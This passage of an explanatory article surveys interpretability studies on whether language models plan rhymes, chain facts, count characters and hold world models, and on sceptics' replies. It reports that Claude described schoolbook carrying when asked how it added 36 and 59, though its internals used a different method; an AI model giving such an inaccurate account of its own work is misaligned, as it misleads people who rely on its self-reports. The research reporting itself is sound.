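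The copy that writes the text is itself a capable language model, so it might infer "rabbit" even if the activation contained only a carrot, a couplet and the sound of "grab it". This is another reason for caution, similar to the objection to nonlinear probes in the Othello work. The copy was also first trained on summaries of what a model would need to predict the next part of a text, which may make it more likely to mention words that have not yet appeared.

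The researchers therefore tested the reading with an edit. In the text for the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and took the difference, Δ. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α is the size of the change relative to the original activation. At α = 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

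The edit worked only about half the time and produced some strange results, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers acknowledge that it may simply have made "mouse" and "house" more likely, because the edited text contained both words. When they replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may be at a different layer or spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The evidence for planning is therefore weaker in Opus 4.6 than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

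The same replacement did work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made it at the layer where Lindsey's team had located the planned word, the model consistently ended its line in "mouse". They scaled the new activation to the same overall size as the one it replaced, so the result doesn't depend on an unnaturally large activation. The experiment came from the same company and used the same couplet, but it supports the original finding with a tool that doesn't use the replacement model or its graphs.

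## Do other models plan their rhymes?

Many other models prepare the sound of a rhyme, but there is little evidence that any model except Claude picks a particular word before it writes the line. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so other researchers study open models, which anyone can download and examine. Four studies in 2026 tested open models on rhyming poems, and their conclusions range from planning in every model to no sign of it. The disagreement is more about which tests to run and what to call planning than about what the models do.

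### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

*What's the plan?*, from January, covers the most models, with 23 from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. (The "27B" in a name such as "Gemma 3 27B" means 27 billion weights.) The paper divides planning into forward planning, which is representing a later word, or only its sound, in advance, and backward planning, which is using that representation to choose the words in between.

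They tested both parts by changing the rhyme inside the model. For example, they averaged the activations for first lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and took the difference:

v = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They then added v at a single token near the end of a new first line. Without the edit, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" by writing about a house that stood for years, "enduring every trick". With the edit, it wrote that the house endured "sun and rain". In all but the models that were weakest at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one had without the edit.

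That result is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The edit worked in every model when the researchers made it at the last word of the first line, where the activations have to carry that word's sound whether or not the model plans ahead. Making "brick" more like "pain" is close to giving the model a different first line, so even a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would end its line differently.

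The test of backward planning is more informative. The researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill the gap. A reader can guess "rain" from "And stood for years, enduring sun and" without knowing that it has to rhyme. If a model ignored the rhyme until the last word, the rest of the line would give no such hint. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, and larger models and those with instruction tuning did so more often. Some of this could come from the subject, since a line about the night is likely to be followed by one ending in "light". But models recovered the right rhyme about as often from the edited lines, although the first lines still pointed to the old rhyme, so the subject probably doesn't explain all of the effect.

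Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026). They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to write a context that suits it. The study is not independent of Anthropic, because Ameisen had worked on the Claude study and Hanna did this work in an Anthropic fellowship.

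The models were given the first lines of 985 couplets to complete, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Attribution graphs showed that the larger models begin the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active, and attention brings in features for the sound of the first line's last word. In one couplet, features for "-ayed" moved from "stayed" to the second line, where they made "laid" more likely.

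Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and activated those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. But those words did not suit the new rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word from the original and edited lines and had the model finish each one, still steering it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme equally often in both. They concluded that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) later cited them as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, which overstates their result.

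Their negative result isn't final, though. If researchers push a model hard enough towards a rhyme, it may produce that rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a difference between the two. *What's the plan?* avoided this problem by removing the first line, along with the edit, before the model filled the gap. But its test is easier to pass, because two or three helpful words at the end of a line are enough.

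Other details in the two studies suggest that the open models keep the sound of the rhyme available and usually start preparing for it a few words before the end of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the effect of the edit, and they mattered mainly towards the end of the line. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model had finished the phrase "in the night".

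### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen found the clearest planning in the choice between "a" and "an", rather than in poetry. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

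In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

When the researchers froze the model's other features, leaving only the direct influence of the "accountant" feature on "an", the effect became much weaker. Most of it must therefore pass through intermediate steps, such as features that promote "a" or "an". This counts against the explanation that the two words simply go together, so that a feature for one promotes the other directly. Their second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", is harder to explain by saying that the model treats a phrase like "an accountant" as one long word. Here the model has to write "is" because one dog remains.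 Some smaller models got the number right but the verb wrong, and wrote that there "are 1 dog".

The ability is inconsistent. In a similar Spanish task, with "el" and "la", the models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. But *What's the plan?* found that all 23 of its models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often when the researchers pushed the answer to a question from "eye" towards "heart".

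This is planning only one word ahead, but it still contradicts the idea that a language model never plans beyond the next word. Anyone can download and test the models that do it.

### Decodable at the line break, but rarely used

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the candidate rhymes appeared at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same pattern in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They tested separately whether the coming rhyme can be decoded at the line break and whether the model uses that information.

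The first test used linear probes trained to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens later. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did much better than such guessing. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly beat probes at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model.

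So the rhyme can be decoded at the line break in all three families. To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui gave a model two first lines that differ only in their last word, "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They then copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, a method called activation patching. If the model takes its rhyme from that token, it should now write a line that rhymes with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear".

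The table shows how often the second line took on the new rhyme when they copied the activations at every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, copying at the line break gave the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. In Llama 3.1 70B, a probe can detect the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing everything there hardly affects the rhyme. The model takes the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The information at the line break may be there only because attention brings in details of nearby words, whether or not later steps need them.

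In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, editing the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, that stops working and editing the line break starts to work, so the rhyme information has moved there. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Replacing the output of just those five at the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced everything there at the best single layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

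These percentages come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions each, and the true figure behind the 63% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. But a second method, which used far more lines and added average differences as in *What's the plan?*, showed the same pattern for the largest model in each family. *What's the plan?* had also reported strong effects at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't rely on the line break alone. In that study, it still rhymed well when later words were blocked from drawing on just one of the line break and the last word, and did badly only when both were blocked.

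Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in prose when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In some models, a probe could often predict the animal from the activations at the end of the request, which other researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But when Hanna and Ameisen copied in the activations from a request that had led to a different animal, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. They add that a later word can be predictable without a plan. For example, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead, but it needs no plan to continue.

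Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme at the end, so their experiment shows where Gemma 3 27B keeps the rhyme but not whether the model chooses the earlier words to fit it. Planning requires both, and the evidence for the second is the fill-the-gap test in *What's the plan?*, which this model passed after edits at the line break as well as at the last word.

### Repeating the Claude experiment on small models

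In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the first line of the carrot couplet. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers called this improvisation.

Their definition of planning is strict. Suppressing a feature must remove the later word and change both the next token and at least one token in between, although a real plan could leave the next token unchanged. Yet the same small model that improvised its rhymes met this definition in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which the code refers to as item 1. A feature for "1" was active early and led the model to write a comma, leaving room for the instruction that would contain the 1. With the feature suppressed, the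 model closed the bracket instead.

Jacopin went further in September 2026 and repeated the type of edit used on Claude in four models with between 0.6 billion and 2.6 billion weights. The edit suppressed features for the expected rhyme and activated one for another word. In one poem, the third line ended in "about", and the text stopped just before the last word of the fourth. Jacopin tried the edit at each token in turn, pushing the model towards "around". It never worked at a line break. At the final token, just before the missing word, it raised the new word's probability to 48% in Gemma 2 2B and, in a similar poem, to 85% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the Qwen3 models, the probability stayed below 1%.

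As a control, Jacopin replaced the chosen feature with randomly selected features, and with random directions of the same size, and repeated the edit at every position. In 25 of 30 trials, a random feature also had its largest effect at or near the end, promoting whatever word it normally promotes. The position of the peak is therefore weak evidence of where the model chooses its rhyme, because almost any edit has the most effect right before the output. The height of the peak is more informative, because no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.3%, while the chosen features reached 48% and 85%. The tendency of edits to work best right before the output doesn't explain the Claude result, where the edit worked several words before the rhyme.

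A model given a poem that lacks only its last word has nothing to plan, so Jacopin also stopped poems at the line break and had the models write the whole last line. When Jacopin pushed Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break, the model began 703 of 720 lines with "around", but this did not make the lines rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

The choice of features might explain this. Jacopin selected features that directly promote a word as output, whereas Lindsey's team traced a finished line back to the features that contributed to it. A feature that makes the model write "around" immediately would produce this result even if the model kept a plan in other features.

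The last experiment avoids the problem because it uses no features. Like Ma and Rui, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, this time in Gemma 2 2B. The second poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the last word, but the model did not use it to rhyme.

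Jacopin presents these results as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not as refuting it. Jacopin estimates that the models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. They also rhyme unreliably. The copying experiment covers one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of the lines the experiment required. The experiment also can't rule out a plan that affects only about one line in a hundred.

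### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What’s the plan?* | 23, from 1B to 32B | Change the rhyme, then see whether the rest of the line leads to it | Signs of planning in all of them, stronger with size and instruction tuning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B | Change features for a later word or sound, then check whether the earlier words suit it | Planning for "a" or "an"; little in couplets |
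| Ma and Rui | 14, from 0.6B to 70B | Copy activations at the line break from a different rhyme | Decodable there in all three families, but used only by Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin | 4, from 0.6B to 2.6B | Repeat the Claude edit, then copy activations | No plan found at the line break |

Part of the disagreement comes from different but accurate descriptions of the same observation. In Qwen3 32B, edits at the last word of the first line change the rhyme, while edits at the line break do almost nothing. *What's the plan?* counts this model among those that plan, because the words before each rhyme also lead up to it. Ma and Rui use "planning site" to mean a place where an edit redirects the rhyme, and they report none at the line break.

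It also matters where in the line researchers test the model. An edit at the last word can't separate a plan from the sound of that word, and an edit at the line break misses any plan the model keeps elsewhere. To tell planning from late rhyming, researchers have to look at the middle of the line. The two studies that did so used different tests.

Size explains some of the remaining differences. Larger models generally show more planning, and Jacopin tested only small ones. But Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break, even though it has almost eight times as many weights as Gemma 2 9B, which does. Nobody has explained why the two Gemma models use it. Tokenization can't be the whole reason. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and don't use the line break.

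The tools are also less reliable than they appear from the numbers. In one Qwen3 model, Jacopin found that activating one feature made the target word 3.5 times as likely, while activating another made it almost 34,000 times as likely, though still improbable. Jacopin also found that the average differences used in *What's the plan?* vary about tenfold in size between models, so the same multiplier may be a mild edit in one model and a drastic edit in another. Failing to find a plan with a hand-picked feature is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The negative results from copying activations are stronger evidence, since that method needs neither a feature nor a multiplier.

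### What this leaves of the claim about Claude

None of these results contradicts the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because one model can plan a rhyme while others don't. Outsiders can't check that finding directly because, as *What's the plan?* points out, the model is closed and the method is complex and expensive. Jacopin adds that Anthropic did not report how strong its edits were, which makes the experiment hard to reproduce even on an open model.

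The two Gemma models make the finding more plausible. Google built them, and outside researchers using much simpler methods still found the rhyme at the line break and showed that it affected what the models wrote. But these models seem to store mostly a sound there. *What's the plan?* reports that trying to make them end a line in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, changed the probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The paper suggests that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

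So far, only Anthropic's own experiments support the strongest version of the rhyme finding, which is that a particular word is active at the line break and shapes the words that lead to it.

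## What do the other commonly cited findings show?

The other commonly cited findings show language models working out facts that aren't in the text, such as a state, a rough sum or a character count, and using them to choose the next word. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model holds only statistics about which words follow which. But none of these findings shows a model doing something other than predicting words, and one comes from a task that is purely next-word prediction.

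### From Dallas to Austin

The paper that reported the rhyme experiment opens with a simpler case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. A model that had memorised a similar sentence could answer without identifying Texas.

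The attribution graph contained both steps. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and these combined with features for state capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside these steps, so the model apparently used both routes.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin would still have made "Austin" more likely.

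In its public summary, Anthropic contrasts this with a "regurgitating" model that outputs "Austin" without having learned how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related. The contrast is fair for this one prompt, because a table of word sequences has no intermediate step that could represent "Texas", and no way to change the capital when the state is changed. Each step could still be a memorised association, since the model must have learned the link between Austin and Texas from text. The experiment shows that Claude can chain two such associations, which a word table cannot do, but this is well short of general reasoning.

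### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey's team also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts share almost no tokens, so a model that only counted word sequences would need separate statistics for each language.

The graphs were similar in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large". The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from English, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

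Two counts measure how much the languages share. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after software removed the less important parts. The first count measures what the model represents. The second is closer to what it relied on for its answer, although a feature can drop out of a graph by falling just below the cut-off.

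A broader test used paragraphs on many subjects and their translations. To measure overlap, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

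The shared features are not neutral between languages, however. The ones for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones, and the researchers describe English as the default.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey's team found that when Claude completed "36+59=", it neither recalled a memorised sum nor used the method taught in schools, which adds the last digits, carries the one and then adds the tens. A large model could have learned the school method or memorised every sum, since there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100.

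The calculation ran along two paths at once. One estimated the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The answer had to be near 92 and end in 5, which gives 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. A graph of the same conversation again showed the two paths and no carrying. Anthropic thinks Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic.

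Both sides can use this result. A critic who says that the model looks up memorised sums is wrong in this case. But Claude combines a rough estimate with a memorised table of single-digit sums, which resembles the collection of narrow rules inside Othello-GPT more than a general procedure for addition. The schoolbook method also needs a memorised table, so memorisation alone doesn't count against Claude. Claude's false explanation of its method helps the critic more, because "stochastic parrot" is quite a good description of a system that recites the textbook account of a calculation it did another way.

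The part of the network that adds digits also works outside arithmetic problems. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a list of scientific references, when Claude had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the reference looks like a sum, so even a model with a list of memorised sums would first have to work out that it needed one. The researchers don't know how Claude works this out.

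### Deciding where to break a line

Old emails, scanned articles and computer code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that continues such a text has to predict when each line will end. People can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take up ten more with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct next token is a line break. To predict this, the model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the coming word.

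The researchers found that Claude stores the character count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions, like a tape measure coiled up in a small box. Marks for similar counts lie close together on the tape, and the coiling keeps the others far enough apart to tell them from one another. This is a compromise between two simpler schemes. With a single number that grows along the line, it would be hard to distinguish 41 from 42 while also leaving room for 150. Using a separate direction in Claude's activations for each count would take 150 directions.

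A second coil represents the width of the earlier lines. Some attention heads in effect rotate one coil relative to the other so that their marks line up when the current count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left on the line. Later features compare this estimate with the length of the expected word.

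The researchers also showed that the model uses the count. To change the count inside the model, they replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with its average value for some other count, and this changed whether Claude broke the line before "aluminum". Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

This rules out a simple version of the claim about word statistics, because the number of characters in a line is not a fact about which words follow which. The finding is also weak evidence against the claim that a model never looks beyond the next word. To decide whether to break the line, Claude has to represent "aluminum", which becomes the word after the break if Claude makes one. The evidence is weak because "aluminum" is also the main alternative to the line break as the next token.

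In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander chose the line-break study because predicting a line break is itself next-token prediction. The finding therefore can't show that Claude does something else, but it does show how much calculation a single prediction can involve. Wrapping lines is an easy task that a basic text editor does with a simple counter, so the six-dimensional curves aren't evidence of great intelligence. They are elaborate because of how a network has to store numbers.

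In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. They found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### A map of the world in Llama 2

Before the work on Claude, the best-known finding from a full-sized language model was that its activations could be used to predict where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not trained on. For places within New York City, the figure was only 36%. A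 similar probe accounted for 84% of the variation in the years historical figures died.

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude in their abstract that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Gurnee announced the result on X as "a literal map of the world", in a post reproduced in the blog article *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023). Tegmark wrote on X that language models are not mere stochastic parrots. Later in the paper they are more careful and conjecture, "but do not show", that these representations support a fuller world model that the system uses for inference.

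Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the objection that Llama might record only which country each place is in, and the probe might then learn where the countries are. To check, they left all the places in one country out of a probe's training data, then tested the probe on them. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents relative positions, and concluded that the probe had memorised the absolute positions.

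Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded within days in *muddles about models*. He accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that a correlation with location is not a map and that researchers had been extracting rough geography from text with much simpler methods since at least 2009. He also noted that the published map placed cities far out in the Atlantic. As a test, his co-author Ernest Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between one of these misplaced cities and a correctly placed one. Davis would have bet "very long odds" that the answer would not follow the map, which would mean the model wasn't using it.

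The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they look, because the probe produced the map and some of the errors may come from the probe. A linear probe trained on longitudes from −180 to 180 could also hardly avoid treating them as a straight scale, with no sign that the two ends meet, which was another of Davis's objections. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes on the smaller model GPT-Neo and scored them by distance on a globe instead. The resulting map had recognisable countries, while the ordinary scoring had produced shapeless blobs.

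The objection about use is stronger and has been only partly answered. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model that responds to dates. They held it at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade in all three examples. Chen and colleagues edited the activations for city names in two small models. The models predicted a city's country better when the edit moved the city's represented location closer to its true coordinates, and worse when the edit moved it away. These edits show that the represented location affects the output, but they don't settle Davis's question, because a model can name a city's country without calculating any distances.

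*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) supports Marcus on another point. Barenholtz repeated the probing with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words tend to appear near a given word. No network processes the name. Probes on these vectors accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in the same coordinates, compared with 88% to 91% for Llama 2. Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Barenholtz also tested vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which separate people who share a name, and these predicted years of death as well as the smallest Llama 2 model did.

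*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation. How often two place names occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places are, so anything that compresses these frequencies will tend to arrange the names like a map. For geography, superficial statistics and a model of the world are therefore compatible, although Gurnee and Tegmark posed them as alternatives. A critic can accept that Llama contains a rough map and still say that it contains only word statistics, because a rough map is already present in those statistics.

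In this comparison, Barenholtz leaves out experiments that edit a model, which researchers have continued to run. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that editing spatial information in language models can redirect their answers to spatial problems. It also describes that information as "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated into decision-making".

### A chessboard

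In the same article, Marcus complained that chatbots still made illegal chess moves. He guessed that if someone stopped a game with ChatGPT after 37 moves, it could not reliably give the number of white bishops left. The following year, Adam Karvonen published a study of a language model trained on chess games. Barenholtz lists the study with the Othello-GPT studies as work that decodes the state of the board from a model's activations.

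The comparison with word vectors weakens this finding less than it weakens the findings about maps, because a city's associations with other words can hint at its location, while locating a chess piece requires following the moves. Suppose White moves a knight to f3, back to g1 and then to h3. In a second game, the knight goes to h3, g1 and then f3, and all other moves are the same. The knight ends up on different squares, but an average of word vectors ignores order, so it would be identical for both games and couldn't show where the knight is.

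The board position can be decoded from a model trained on chess, which counts against the general idea that a model trained to predict moves can only learn correlations between them. This doesn't test Marcus's guess, which was about whether a chatbot trained on all kinds of text could answer questions about the game.

### Words that Claude doesn't write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much larger study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses newer models and a different tool to revisit the question behind the Dallas example, whether a model reasons through steps it never writes down.

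The tool looks for patterns in the activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

where h is the activations at one token in that layer, and h′ is the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one. J therefore estimates how a small change now would affect what the model is about to write, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into scores for words gives a readable list. The researchers call the patterns behind these lists the J-space. About 25 of them are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

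In the central experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was on the list in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 questions with a hidden middle step, each time substituting a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the substitute in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5. These rates are more informative than the single Dallas example.

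The pattern for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

The study also found that some tasks don't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

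| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

An experiment on line breaks gave a similar result. When Claude continued a text of fixed width, no numbers appeared on the list, and swapping one number's pattern for another's did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So Claude can use the same count both to break lines and to report their length, and routine next-token prediction bypasses the J-space.

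The researchers claim that the J-space works like the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, a small store that many parts of the brain can read. Their evidence for this sharing is less consistent than the publicity suggests. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes one exchange of "France" for "China" that correctly changes the answers to four questions. Across 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team, reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

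The paper comes close to arguing against the reductive claim when it describes the contents of the J-space as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article for IBM, similarly presents the method as a look at "thinking" that happens before any words come out. Much of the public reaction concerned consciousness instead, with many readers taking Anthropic to be claiming it for Claude, although the company says that its experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences, a question that two founders of the workspace theory take up in a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

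The spider experiment is strong evidence against "only word statistics", because the model inferred an animal that no one had named and then used it. It is weaker evidence that the model does something other than prediction, because the method finds patterns by their effect on words the model might produce later, and so selects for patterns that are useful in producing text. Anthropic also reports that the J-space exists after pretraining, before Claude learns to act as an assistant, and that at this stage it mostly tracks what the model needs to predict the coming text.

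## What do sceptics reply, and do the replies hold?

The sceptics' replies weaken the conclusions people draw from these findings more than they weaken the findings themselves. Few well-known sceptics have discussed the rhyme experiment. Three months after Anthropic announced it, Marcus explained at length in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* why he thinks language models lack world models, but he didn't mention the experiment. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati don't appear to have answered it directly either. The sceptics' general objections still apply to it, some better than others.

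### "They are still next-token predictors"

A reader of Kelsey Piper's column in The Argument argued that tuning only shifts a model's next-token probabilities and that almost all the information was in the model before tuning. The reader also argued that companies work hard to make the output sound like a character speaking, and that the illusion lasts until someone jailbreaks the model by writing a prompt that gets it to break its rules.

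Sceptics are right that a language model outputs next-token predictions, but not much follows from that. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a "redescription fallacy", the argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason. They find two mistakes in it. The first is ignoring the later stages of training, though sceptics can answer that a tuned model still outputs token probabilities. The second, which Scott Alexander also pointed out, is treating the goal of training as a complete description of the trained system. Sceptics have no answer to this, since "it predicts the next token" is true of both a table of word counts and a network that tracks the state of a board game.

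The reader's remark about information makes the Othello finding more relevant. If almost everything in a chatbot comes from pretraining, then a network with no other training, such as Othello-GPT, is a fair place to look for what pretraining can produce.

The February 2026 essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* compares training a model to making notes in a "statistical word ledger", which the model then consults to answer each prompt. The essay calls this account of a model's inner workings simplistic but defensible. In its example, a user asks "What is a splurge minus a gibbons?" and the model supposedly consults its ledger as usual. But a ledger, like a literal table of word counts, fails here because it has no entry for a question that nobody had asked before.

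The essay's practical argument doesn't depend on how accurate a language model's world model is. The essay grants that millions of people find language models useful, but opposes them in schools because they spare students the effort that learning requires.

Some limits do follow from how these models work. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs a token. Millière and Buckner note that this makes some problems provably impossible to solve in a single pass. But a model can solve more of them if it writes out intermediate steps, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. Current models therefore solve long problems partly by producing one token at a time.

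No experiment could show that language models don't output next-token probabilities. But according to a comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Othello debate), who co-wrote the original "stochastic parrots" paper, limited the phrase's scope in 2026. She wrote that "AI systems", as distinct from language models, don't count as stochastic parrots.

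### "A toy game says little about language models"

A sceptic can accept all the findings about Othello-GPT and still doubt that a chatbot keeps track of anything, because Othello is a small, closed game with no hidden information. Beckmann and Queloz think the Othello results are important, but they call the model a "fruit fly" experiment and warn against extrapolating from it.

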